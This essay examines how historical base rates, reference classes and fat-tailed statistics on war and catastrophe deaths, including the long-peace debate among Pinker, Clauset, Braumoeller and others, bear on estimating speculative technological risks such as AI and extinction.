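# Using economic and political trends to judge speculative technological risks, and where the reasoning fails

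## How a past trend becomes evidence about a new technology

Many of the dangers that people attribute to new technologies have never happened. No war has yet involved nuclear strikes from both sides, and no AI system has overthrown a government. Without past cases to count, people often judge the likelihood of such events from longer records of related matters, such as deaths in war, coups, economic growth, and whether earlier predictions of disaster came true. Most of these records look reassuring. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, claims that violence has declined over the long run. Sceptics therefore cite them against warnings of catastrophe. Critics answer that past trends depended on conditions that a new technology may change.

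The sceptic's inference has three steps: the record shows a real pattern, a lasting process produced it, and the new technology falls under that process. For example, an insurer might set the premium for a new airliner from the accident record of older ones. Accidents per flight have fallen for decades because designers, airlines and regulators learn from each crash. The same sorts of firms, under the same regulators, will build and fly the new aircraft.

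Any part of this inference can fail. The fall in accidents may be an artefact, if airlines have stopped reporting some of them or if the chart begins in an unusually bad year. The learning may have stopped, perhaps because the regulator lost its inspectors last spring. Or the new machine may be a pilotless air taxi, which flies like the others but lacks the trained crews who did much to prevent accidents. The inference is also weaker for the gravest dangers, because an industry can learn from crashes only if it survives them. Past improvement through trial and error therefore offers little reassurance about a technology whose failure could kill everyone.

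### The outside view and the inside view

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred over a period of time or in a set of past cases, called the reference class. The argument for starting from base rates comes from psychology. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes what a forecaster knows about the particular case, such as a new novel's author, style and plot, from what is known about the class, such as how novels usually sell. People rely on information about the particular case even when it is scanty and unreliable. This habit makes planners too optimistic. For example, a strike, a late delivery or freak weather could each stop a building from opening on time. If there are ten such possible mishaps, independent of each other and each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%, but a planner who considers them one at a time will see each as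 unlikely and expect no delay.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes how he came upon the distinction. In the 1970s he led a team writing a high-school textbook for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Minutes earlier, the expert's own estimate had been as optimistic as the others'. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the forecaster should adjust from there.

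Forecasting from the record of similar cases is the outside view. Forecasting from the causes and details of the case at hand is the inside view. (Writers have since stretched both terms, enough that some would like to drop them, as the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes.)

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) turned the outside view into a procedure for large construction projects. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but still comparable to the new project, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Costs had exceeded ordinary forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, and forecasts had not improved over seventy years of data. Britain's transport department and Treasury adopted the method for large transport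 projects in 2004.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, describe a strong general tendency to treat problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) cites research on IT projects in which managers who thought their project was unique performed significantly worse than other managers. Sceptics about technological catastrophe therefore have a serious point when they distrust the claim that a new technology has no useful precedent, since similar claims have a poor record elsewhere.

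It is less clear how far the point carries from railways to catastrophes, and the method's founders acknowledged this. Flyvbjerg grants that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky thought some problems were essentially unique, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. They also addressed the objection that their method will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many others, which isn't worthwhile in most situations. That is a good answer for a publisher, but it is weaker where one missed catastrophe would do more harm than a great many false alarms, though the false alarms would still do some harm.

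Their procedure does at least show how the two views can combine. Start from the class average and move towards the intuitive estimate in proportion to how well such intuitions predict:

forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Suppose books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. If the editor can pick the better seller from 80% of pairs of manuscripts, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. If ρ were zero, the forecast would be 4,000 whatever the editor expected. Much of the disagreement over speculative risks is about the size of ρ, which determines how far detailed arguments about a technology nobody has yet seen fail should move an estimate away from the historical average. Few predictions of that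 sort have been scored, so there is little data from which to measure ρ.

### One case, many classes

The formula also needs a class average, but a single case belongs to many classes. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) formally states this difficulty, known as the reference class problem. If a case e belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one than in the other, then the frequencies alone do not give an unambiguous probability for e.

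*Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 essay by a superforecaster (a person with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments), illustrates the trade-off in choosing a reference class with the life expectancy of Kim Jong Un. North Korean men live to 68 on average. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators of small countries seem a better class than either North Korean men or Kim's family. Dictators of small nuclear powers who watched Gaddafi give up his weapons programme and die would be better still, but Kim is the only member of that class. Kahneman and Tversky had earlier described the same trade-off in predicting a book's sales. A broad class of books provides plenty of data but resembles the new book poorly, while the same author's earlier books resemble it more closely but may not span the range in which its sales will fall.

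The essay suggests that for AI, the economist Robin Hanson would probably choose the reference class of supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much capital. AI has since left that class. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, might choose a sped-up version of the evolution of intelligence. Each choice presupposes a model of what AI is, so choosing a reference class still relies on the inside view. Consulting several models, as the essay advises, is sensible but doesn't settle how much weight to give each one.

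*The Outside View isn't magic*, a 2017 essay, uses the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side insists that the convenient examples belong in the comparison and the awkward ones don't. It proposes explaining the trend instead. Once people know why a pattern holds, they can check whether the cause is present in the new case and no longer need to argue about how to classify it. However, some strong trends lack an agreed explanation. The essay's example is Moore's law, the decades-long exponential improvement in computer chips, for which it offers several partial causes, including the possibility that chip companies used the law to set their own targets. A forecaster can reasonably extend such a trend for a while, but has no good way to say which changes would end it.

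### What a clean record allows

Even if the feared outcome has never occurred in the chosen reference class, that does not imply that the risk is zero. Two old formulas can roughly estimate the remaining risk.

Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession in the eighteenth century. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it occurs in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For a machine that has run 100 times without failing, the chance of failure on the next run is 1/102, or just under 1%. The rule assumes that every failure rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first trial. In effect, it adds two imaginary runs to the record, one with a failure and one without.

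The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate instead of a best guess. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So 100 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 3%, but at any higher rate they would occur less than about one time in twenty. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications.

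The same arithmetic applies when the trials are years. A century without a given disaster, treated as 100 independent trials, is still consistent with an annual risk of 3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster in the next 25 years is 53%. The clean record is serious evidence against annual risks above 3%, but it doesn't show that a 3% risk is likely.

Where the estimate falls between zero and the bound depends on the prior assumption. The uniform prior behind Laplace's rule gives about 1% for the machine, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" starting point, gives about 0.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such supposedly uninformative priors can give conflicting advice, and recommends putting what one knows into the prior. For a new technology, inside-view knowledge therefore enters the estimate even when the data are all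 zeros. The zeros also need checking. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long.

### Changing processes and extreme events

Both formulas assume that the trials are independent and that the failure rate stays constant. Bertrand Russell's chicken, in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), shows what happens when the rate changes. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. After 100 daily feedings, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 101/102 that the chicken will be fed the next day, and this estimate is highest on the morning it is killed. Some knowledge of farming would have improved the prediction, but more days of feeding would not. The story is a weak argument against trends in general because it can be told about any regularity, including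 the great majority that hold. A critic needs a specific reason to expect a particular trend to end.

Extrapolating from a past record is safe when the record comes from what statisticians call a stationary process, one whose underlying probabilities do not change over time even though its outcomes vary, such as a fair roulette wheel. Steady growth or decline is not strictly stationary, and extrapolating it requires the rate of change to stay constant. A structural break is a change in the process that produced the record, so that the old record no longer describes it. For example, after engineers dam a river, a century of earlier flood measurements no longer describes the river downstream. Breaks in the rate of rare events are hard to see from the outcomes alone. If the annual risk of some disaster doubled from 2% to 4%, the chance of ten quiet years would fall only from 82% to 66%, so a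 calm decade would hardly distinguish the two. Evidence of the break would have to come from outside the record of outcomes, as when forecasters know that a dam has been built.

Past averages can mislead even when the underlying process is stable, if its distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme events are common enough to dominate totals and averages. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, call a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of an event at least as large as x falls off as a power, x^(−α), for large x. A smaller α means a fatter tail, and when α is 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite. They therefore object to comparing epidemics with falls from ladders. Deaths from ladders vary little from year to year, while a single epidemic can cause more deaths than decades of ordinary years, so an average over a quiet period is a poor guide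 to the risk.

The property also limits how well the worst case so far indicates how bad future cases could be. *Regression to the Tail* (2020) reports values of α between 1.2 and 1.7 for cost overruns at the Olympic Games. In a power law with α = 1.5, an event that breaks the record is on average three times as large as the previous record.

### Steinhardt's count of catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt used these tools to estimate how often disasters kill a large share of humanity. He took death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour, and divided each by the world population when the event began. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Of these, 17 killed at least 1% within a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of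 those 17 occurred after 1500, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. For events that kill at least 10%, his rate is 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

The two rates fit a fat-tailed distribution with α = 1, in which events ten times as severe happen a tenth as often. If this pattern holds even for the most severe events, those that kill more than 10% of humanity account for as many expected deaths as those that kill between 1% and 10%, despite being ten times rarer.

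Steinhardt says that many of the numbers in his data are guesswork, and he suspects that much of the apparent rise in catastrophes in the 1500s and the 1900s reflects better record-keeping. In two statistical tests, he could not reject a constant rate between 1500 and 1900, but this is weaker than evidence that the rate was constant. Catastrophes became markedly rarer after about 1950. On his broader definition, Steinhardt counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second. He thinks better food production may have reduced famine permanently and is less sure about war. The record may therefore contain a structural break toward fewer catastrophes, so a forecaster has to decide whether to rely on the past five centuries or only the past seven decades.

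Forecasters can disagree even about which unit of time to use. World output doubled as many times after 1900 as between the year 0 and 1900, so a forecaster who measured time in doublings instead of years would expect far more catastrophes per decade now. Steinhardt doubts that the data show this increase, but he did not test it.

He also tried a second reference class, the extinction of other species. The fossil record suggests about one extinction per species per million years. At that rate, about 4% of mammal species would have gone extinct between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, but about 34% did. He follows research that attributes these losses mainly to humans and partly to a changing climate. A threatened species' long survival was therefore very weak evidence about its prospects, and the arrival of an unusually adaptable predator mattered far more.

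Steinhardt's most useful argument is that historical base rates matter even if the present seems very different from the past, because they help to show what is actually new. People have introduced many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition, so novelty alone should barely raise our estimate of a technology's risk. A technology deserves more worry if it shares properties with the things that have killed on a large scale, which he sorts into large natural events, self-replicating organisms to which the victims had not adapted, and coordinated groups of people seeking resources or power. Engineered pathogens, for example, replicate themselves, and nuclear weapons raise the worst-case damage from war.

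Steinhardt's premise about technology depends on how the deaths are classified. His lists sort them by immediate cause, so they don't count the ships that carried European diseases to the Americas, or the guns of the world wars, as technological disasters. He also leaves open whether technological catastrophes are becoming more common but are still too small to appear in his data. The method is still useful despite this objection, because it directs attention to mechanisms that one can examine. AI can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and perhaps learn to coordinate in very large groups. For these reasons, he added ten percentage points to the 5% chance, based on the historical count, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. The ten points are his own judgement, which he left to a later essay to defend.

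## Wars since 1945 and whether the decline is real

Steinhardt was unsure whether the fall in major wars after 1950 reflects a lasting change. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker makes the best-known case that it does. He claims that violence has declined over millennia as well as decades, "from the waging of wars to the spanking of children", and tracks homicides, executions, bans on slavery and torture, and corporal punishment in schools, among other trends. He later wrote a chapter in another book extending the argument to threats to humanity's existence.

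Pinker's claim about war is narrower and, as Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm*, rests mainly on the decades since 1945. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period the "long peace" because the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war for forty years despite many provocations. Scholars now use the term both for the absence of direct war between great powers and for a wider decline in war deaths since 1945. Pinker adds a "New Peace" after the Cold War. He describes European war before 1945 as a series of rises and falls, so the lack of a steady decline does not contradict him.

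Pinker compares wars by dividing their deaths by the world population at the time, which changes their ranking a good deal. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) lists middle estimates of 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China and 73 million for the Second World War. By those figures, the rebellion killed about 5.4% of humanity and the world war about 3.2%.

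Pinker thinks that people still have violent impulses but that their surroundings give them less reason to act on them. A strong state punishes aggressors, so its subjects have less need to arm themselves or take revenge, and trade makes neighbours more valuable alive. Self-control, morality and reason then prevail more often over predation, dominance, sadism and revenge, as listed in *An End to War?*, a project page from Ohio State University's Mershon Center. *The World Is Not Falling Apart*, an article that Pinker co-wrote in late 2014, adds peacekeeping, negotiated settlements and a near-taboo on conquering territory as causes in recent decades.

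### Homicide is the stronger half of the case

The fall in homicide has good support. *The World Is Not Falling Apart* reports that homicide rates had fallen over the previous fifteen years in 67 of the 88 countries with reliable figures. It also reports that the estimated world rate fell from 7.1 per 100,000 people in 2003 to 6.2 in 2012, though the world figures include what it calls "heroic guesstimates" for countries that keep poor records. Longer series exist only for a few places. In Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, found usable rates for the United States from the 1600s and for some European countries from the 1300s, and the European rates fell greatly.

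Homicide figures are also easier to interpret than war figures, because homicides are mostly separate events that each kill few people. If a country's homicide rate halves and stays there for twenty years, chance is a poor explanation. But the two world wars dominate the record of war deaths over the past two centuries, so a decline in average war deaths may mean only that no third war of that size has happened yet.

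### How a quiet period can arise by chance

Pinker knew that war deaths have a fat tail, and wrote in *Better Angels* that a war with 100 million deaths was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". His critics argue that a fat tail can also make a constant risk look like a decline. If the size of each war is drawn at random from a fixed distribution in which nearly all wars are small, most periods of several decades will contain no enormous war. Someone who starts counting just after the largest war on record will almost certainly see an improvement, even though the distribution hasn't changed.

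The political scientist Bear Braumoeller calculated how long the world would have to go without a systemic war, meaning one that engulfs the major powers, to establish a trend. The past five centuries contain about two such wars per century, or a 2% chance in any year. At that rate, the Mershon Center reports, it would take 150 years. If the risk stayed at 2%, the probability of 70 years without a systemic war would be 0.98⁷⁰, or 24%, which is unremarkable. The probability falls to 5% only after about 150 years.

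Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record. They collected 565 conflicts between AD 60 and 2015 with more than 3,000 deaths each, counting civilians as well as soldiers and including mass killings under Stalin and Mao. Many of the death tolls are very unreliable. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion run from 8 million to 36 million, partly because they rely on a tax census, and the rebellion may have left fewer census-takers as well as fewer taxpayers.

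They dealt with this by treating each death toll as a range and drawing a number at random between the lowest and highest estimates. They also built 100,000 artificial samples by deleting up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, and another 100,000 by resampling the list with replacement. The shape of the tail hardly changed. Their shape parameter, which is 1/α in the notation used for epidemics above, was about 1.5, so α is about 0.67. In more than 99% of the artificial samples, α stayed below 1, which makes the theoretical average infinite.

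An infinite average is impossible here, since no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the death tolls before fitting the curve:

z = L − H × log[(H − y)/(H − L)]

Here y is the death toll, L is the smallest toll in the sample and H is the world population. For ordinary wars z is almost the same as y, but as y approaches the whole population, z goes to infinity. They fitted the tail to z and converted back, which gave a finite average. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to the population of 2015, the estimated average is about 37 million deaths, while the average of the recorded conflicts is about 18 million. On this estimate, the recorded average is about half the true one because the record is too short to include a representative number of the very worst wars. The estimate depends on the curve holding for wars far larger than any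 yet fought. Attempts to calculate the chance of human extinction from the same kind of data depend on the same assumption.

Analyzing the gaps between large wars requires less extrapolation. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average, with a typical deviation of 114 years. If such wars arrive at random at a constant rate, a sixty-year period has about an even chance of containing none. Pinker's preferred measure, which scales past deaths up to today's population, shortens the average gap to 35 years, so sixty years without such a war would be more surprising. For the period since 1500, Cirillo and Taleb could not reject the hypothesis that large conflicts occur at a constant rate.

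In their abstract, they describe these findings as at variance with the long peace. Later in the paper they write, more carefully, that the data are "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change, and the gaps support no stronger conclusion. Spagat and colleagues set the study aside because its data are not public and it did not test for a change at any particular date.

### Clauset's simulated histories

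Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used a shorter and cleaner record, the Correlates of War database, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Clauset compared these wars with a stationary model that Lewis Fry Richardson had proposed in the mid-twentieth century, in which wars break out at random at a constant rate and their sizes follow a fixed power law. The record fits the model well, with a new war every 1.91 years on average.

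Clauset then counted large wars, defined as the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could produce such a lull, he kept the starting date of every war, gave each a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes, and repeated this many times. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so a lull like this is typical even when the distribution of war sizes doesn't change.

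However, the 62% is the chance of such a lull somewhere in the record. The chance for one stretch picked in advance is lower. At the average rate for the whole period, the expected number of large wars in 64 years is about 8.5, and a simple Poisson model gives about a 15% chance of five or fewer. If the rate did not change, the post-war decades were somewhat lucky, but still well within what statisticians accept as chance.

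*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) also ran the simulation forward, assuming that large wars continue at the slow post-war rate. It estimated that the long peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Even if no large war had followed 2003, the trend would become significant only a few decades sooner.

He calls the stability of the record a "profound mystery", because population, trade, weapons and the number of states changed enormously over the same two centuries. Regional changes may have cancelled out, as Europe became peaceful after 1945 while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, the constant worldwide rate is a coincidence, and a forecaster has little reason to expect it to continue.

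### Braumoeller on starting wars and escalating them

Braumoeller separated how often states start conflicts from how large the conflicts become, which a count of deaths combines. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he found that the median rate of conflict initiation quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, leaving aside jumps during the world wars, and then fell by more than half. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), which quotes the passage, adds that the falling rate is "not entirely reassuring". The drop is recent and began from a very high level, so it doesn't show a long decline.

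He found no sign that small wars had become less likely to grow. He estimated that once a war has passed 1,000 battle deaths, it has about a 50% chance of becoming as deadly to combatants as the Iraq War of 1990, and a 2% chance of matching the First World War. Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that if states go on fighting 50 wars per century, the coming century has about a 13% chance of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population. In his account, leaders escalate because they dislike losing, and a series of individually reasonable decisions can end in a catastrophe nobody intended.

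Pinker objected in an email to National Geographic that Braumoeller lumped major wars together with "trivial shots across the bow". Firing cruise missiles into Sudan, as the United States did in 1998, carried far less risk of escalation than invading Iraq in 2003. The objection is reasonable against the initiation rates, which count small uses of force, but weaker against the escalation estimates, which start from conflicts that have already killed a thousand people.

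The economist Spagat made a more damaging objection in a review of the book. Braumoeller fitted power laws to the sizes of wars before and after the Second World War, failed to reject the hypothesis that their slopes were equal, and then treated the two distributions as identical. But a slope describes only how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger, so two periods could have the same slope even if one had half as many wars. Spagat also objected that Braumoeller extended his curves two or three orders of magnitude beyond the largest war in the data.

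### Studies that find a change

Other researchers have looked for a date at which the pattern shifted. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) studied the same sort of data as Clauset, 95 interstate wars from 1816 to 2007, but modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths and not just its extreme end. They found that the most likely change point was 1950, with smaller wars afterwards. The date is uncertain, and Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

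Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes in battle deaths around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, as well as around the 1830s and 1994. The changes around 1910 and 1950 fit the idea that an exceptionally violent period began and then ended better than they fit the idea of a long movement toward peace.

Some results depend on whether war deaths are divided by population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, examined 570 civil and interstate wars from 1816 to 2007. He split the record at each possible year and estimated the probability that large wars made up a smaller share of all wars afterward. The average probability of a decline never rose above 0.37 with raw death counts, but it passed 0.66, his threshold for calling a decline likely, when he divided deaths by world population.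 On that measure, the best candidate for the turning point was 1947. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, likewise retested Clauset's no-change hypothesis with deaths per 100,000 people. Spagat and colleagues report that a later study by the same pair found a downward shift from 1950, but only when deaths were adjusted for population.

Clauset argues against dividing war deaths by population because doing so assumes that every person adds equally to the world's violence, so that doubling the population of Canada would make a war in Yemen bloodier. Population has grown so fast that the division will almost always produce a decline, even if wars stay the same. Spagat and colleagues defend the practice by comparing it with crime statistics. India had more than twelve times as many homicides as El Salvador in 2018 but less than a sixteenth of the rate, and both facts are useful.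 The two sides are partly answering different questions. Deaths per head measure a person's risk of dying in war in a given period, and by that measure there is a good case that things have improved. A forecaster who wants to know whether states have become less likely to fight a very large war also needs the raw counts, and the evidence of a decline in those is weaker.

The strongest evidence for a decline comes from better data. Spagat and colleagues criticise the Correlates of War list of interstate wars because it includes a nineteenth- or early twentieth-century war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. As a result, it contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and China appears peaceful until 1884. It also omits the American Civil War and the Taiping Rebellion, in which tens of millions of people may have died. These omissions make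 the nineteenth century look calmer than it was and hide any later improvement.

The Project Mars database covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, whether or not the fighters were states. Before 1951, these wars began at a rate of about 1.34 a year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few would be below 0.0001. For wars above the median size, with more than 4,178 soldiers killed, the earlier rate predicts about 40 and there were 28. The probability of so few at that rate is a little over 0.03.

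For the largest quarter of wars by raw deaths, which matter most here, they found no good evidence of a slowdown. The overall result also depends heavily on the nineteenth century, which had many colonial wars. When the comparison is only with the rate for 1900–1950, the probability rises to 0.07. The typical war after 1950 also killed more soldiers than the typical earlier war, though fewer relative to world population. Conventional wars have very probably become less frequent, but it is still unclear whether the largest ones have.

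Battle deaths are an imperfect measure of war. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that better military medicine has turned many deaths into injuries, so a fall in deaths overstates the fall in fighting. Spagat and colleagues accept that medicine has had this effect but count the lives saved as part of the decline. That is fair when measuring how many people wars kill, but better medicine does not make war less likely. Spagat and colleagues add that disease once killed more soldiers than combat did, and counts of battle deaths leave out the large fall in deaths from disease.

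### What a failed test leaves open

Clauset's failure to reject a constant process would be strong evidence of constancy if his test would probably have detected a change. Spagat and colleagues simulated a slowdown after 1950 and counted how often a test of this kind detected it. For wars above the median size, the test had less than an even chance of detecting a 30% slowdown. It would probably miss a slowdown of 10% or 20% even if wars of every size were included. Clauset similarly acknowledges that his result rules out only a dramatic change.

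Comparing two hypotheses directly shows the same weakness. Suppose the annual risk of a systemic war was 2% until 1945. The probability of 80 years without such a war was about 20% if the risk stayed at 2%, and about 45% if it fell to 1%. The absence of such a war is therefore a little over twice as likely if the risk halved. Someone who began with even odds between the two hypotheses should now be about 69% confident that the risk halved. Someone who already had good reasons to think so, and began at four to one, should be about 90% confident.

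Most of the disagreement, then, is about the causes of peace. Clauset told the magazine Nautilus that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten the wait of 100 to 140 years. A known cause of peace deserves real weight, but how much should depend on whether there is evidence for it apart from the death counts, since almost anyone can find an explanation for a curve after seeing it.

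The Korean War does fairly well by this standard. Each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed after terrible losses, and the great powers then mostly respected each other's spheres of influence. Spagat and colleagues cite Robert Jervis and other historians and political scientists who called the war a turning point decades before statisticians picked out 1950. Spagat and colleagues also point to the end of decolonisation, which removed one source of wars, and to research showing that UN peacekeeping works. The University of York suggested peacekeeping and international cooperation as possible causes of the improvement that Fagan and colleagues found over the past 30 years.

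For a decline in war to last, its cause also has to keep operating. Few colonies remain to fight for independence, so the drop in wars of independence will probably last, but an understanding between Washington and Moscow could lapse with a change of leaders. Clauset adds that a forecaster should count the causes of war, including the collapse of alliances and the slide of democracies into autocracy, as carefully as the causes of peace. In a statement published by the University of Colorado (2018), he also doubted that any one leader or coalition has much effect on the system in the long run. Braumoeller's preferred explanation, international orders such as the Western liberal one, involves both peace and war. He found that these orders keep peace among their members but raise the chance of war with rival orders.

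### The record up to 2025

Recent figures are much worse than those available to Pinker in 2011. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a standard source on organised violence, counted 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Both numbers are the highest since the series began in 1946, according to Uppsala University's June 2026 release. Thirteen of the conflicts had at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year and so counted as wars, the most wars since 1992.

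Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, the second-deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 of the deaths. Another 76,500 people died in one-sided violence against civilians, largely because of massacres around El Fasher in Sudan. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), an overview from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, puts the total at more than 255,000, using data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program.

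Part of Pinker's case has aged badly. UCDP counted 33 state-based conflicts in 2013, so *The World Is Not Falling Apart* could describe the fall in conflicts after the Cold War as intact, but the number has since almost doubled. The article also judged that the fighting in Ukraine was far more likely to end in an uneasy stalemate than in a repeat of the First World War, and noted that Russia had so far sent disguised soldiers rather than tank divisions. Russia invaded openly in 2022. The comparison with the First World War may still have been too gloomy, but the article did not allow for an outcome between the two, a very large war confined to one country.

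Other parts of his case still hold. War deaths in 2025 come to about three per 100,000 people, compared with roughly 400 per 100,000 a year during the Second World War. The great powers did not fight each other directly. Critics who say that seventy quiet years are too few to establish a trend cannot consistently treat a few violent years as proof that it has ended, because a fat-tailed process with a constant underlying risk produces violent spells as well as quiet ones. In 2023, Spagat and colleagues thought the war in Ukraine almost certainly belonged in the largest quarter of conventional wars since 1800, but that it could not by itself reverse their findings.

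We can learn more from the bad years about what keeps the peace than about how often wars occur. If a near-taboo on conquest helped keep the peace, a large state's attempt to seize its neighbour's territory is direct evidence that the taboo has weakened, however many other wars there were that year. The rise from two interstate conflicts to eight is weaker evidence, because UCDP counts conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, and some of the eight were brief clashes.

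### Everyday violence and extreme violence

Karnofsky asked whether the fall in homicide was large enough to outweigh the wars. *Better Angels* never combines the two in a single long-run series, so he made a rough attempt on Cold Takes. He took the hundred deadliest wars and atrocities from a list that Pinker also used, spread each one's deaths over its duration, and divided the results by world population.

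The result has no clear trend between the thirteenth century and the twentieth. Wars and atrocities killed about 98 people per 100,000 a year in the thirteenth century, 105 in the seventeenth, 45 in the nineteenth and 81 in the twentieth. Genghis Khan's conquests caused most of the thirteenth-century deaths. The two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao killed about 50 people per 100,000 a year, averaged over the twentieth century. That rate matches the homicide rates of the most murderous countries today, and Karnofsky judges it enough to offset Europe's fall in homicide from the Middle Ages to the Enlightenment.

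Long-run estimates of violent death are uncertain. These ones rely on guesses about the world's homicide rate for most of history, and some historians put the deaths under Genghis Khan at less than half the figure used here. With those guesses, the total rate of violent death is flat or unclear from about 500 BCE until at least the Industrial Revolution. Only the period since the mid-twentieth century has low rates of both homicide and deaths from atrocities, and that period is short for a record in which a single atrocity can dominate a century's death toll.

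Karnofsky suggests, in an interpretation he admits is a little provocative, that as states grew stronger and more orderly, everyday violence fell but the risk of rare and extreme violence rose, offsetting some or all of the gain. He thinks this may still be happening, with few violent deaths in an ordinary year but a higher risk of global catastrophe than ever before. His figures fit the historical claim but don't prove it. The claim about the present needs separate evidence about weapons and other technologies, since we would see a low death toll whether the risk had risen or fallen. If he is right, the strong state, which Pinker credits with much of the decline, also helped make the largest wars possible, because a government that can stop its subjects from killing each other can also conscript and arm millions of them.

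## From war deaths to the chance of human extinction

Some researchers have used the record of war deaths to estimate the chance that a war will kill everyone. The Second World War, the largest in the data, killed roughly 3% of humanity, so they have to extrapolate far beyond any war on record. Using the same database of wars since 1816, one researcher estimated the annual risk at about one in 8,000 and another at one in 16 trillion.

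### The power law

Most such estimates start from a power law, which gives the probability that a war kills at least x people:

P(X ≥ x) = (x/x_min)^(−k)

x_min is the size at which the pattern begins, and k is the α of the earlier sections. (Many studies of war use α for k + 1, so the values of k below are their α minus 1.) A war at least ten times larger is about a third as likely if k is 0.5 (10^(−0.5) ≈ 0.32), and a hundredth as likely if k is 2.

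The difference becomes huge over a long extrapolation. The Second World War caused about 16.6 million battle deaths, and 8 billion is about 480 times as many. With k = 0.5, about one in 22 wars at least as large as the Second World War would reach 8 billion deaths, compared with about one in 230,000 with k = 2.

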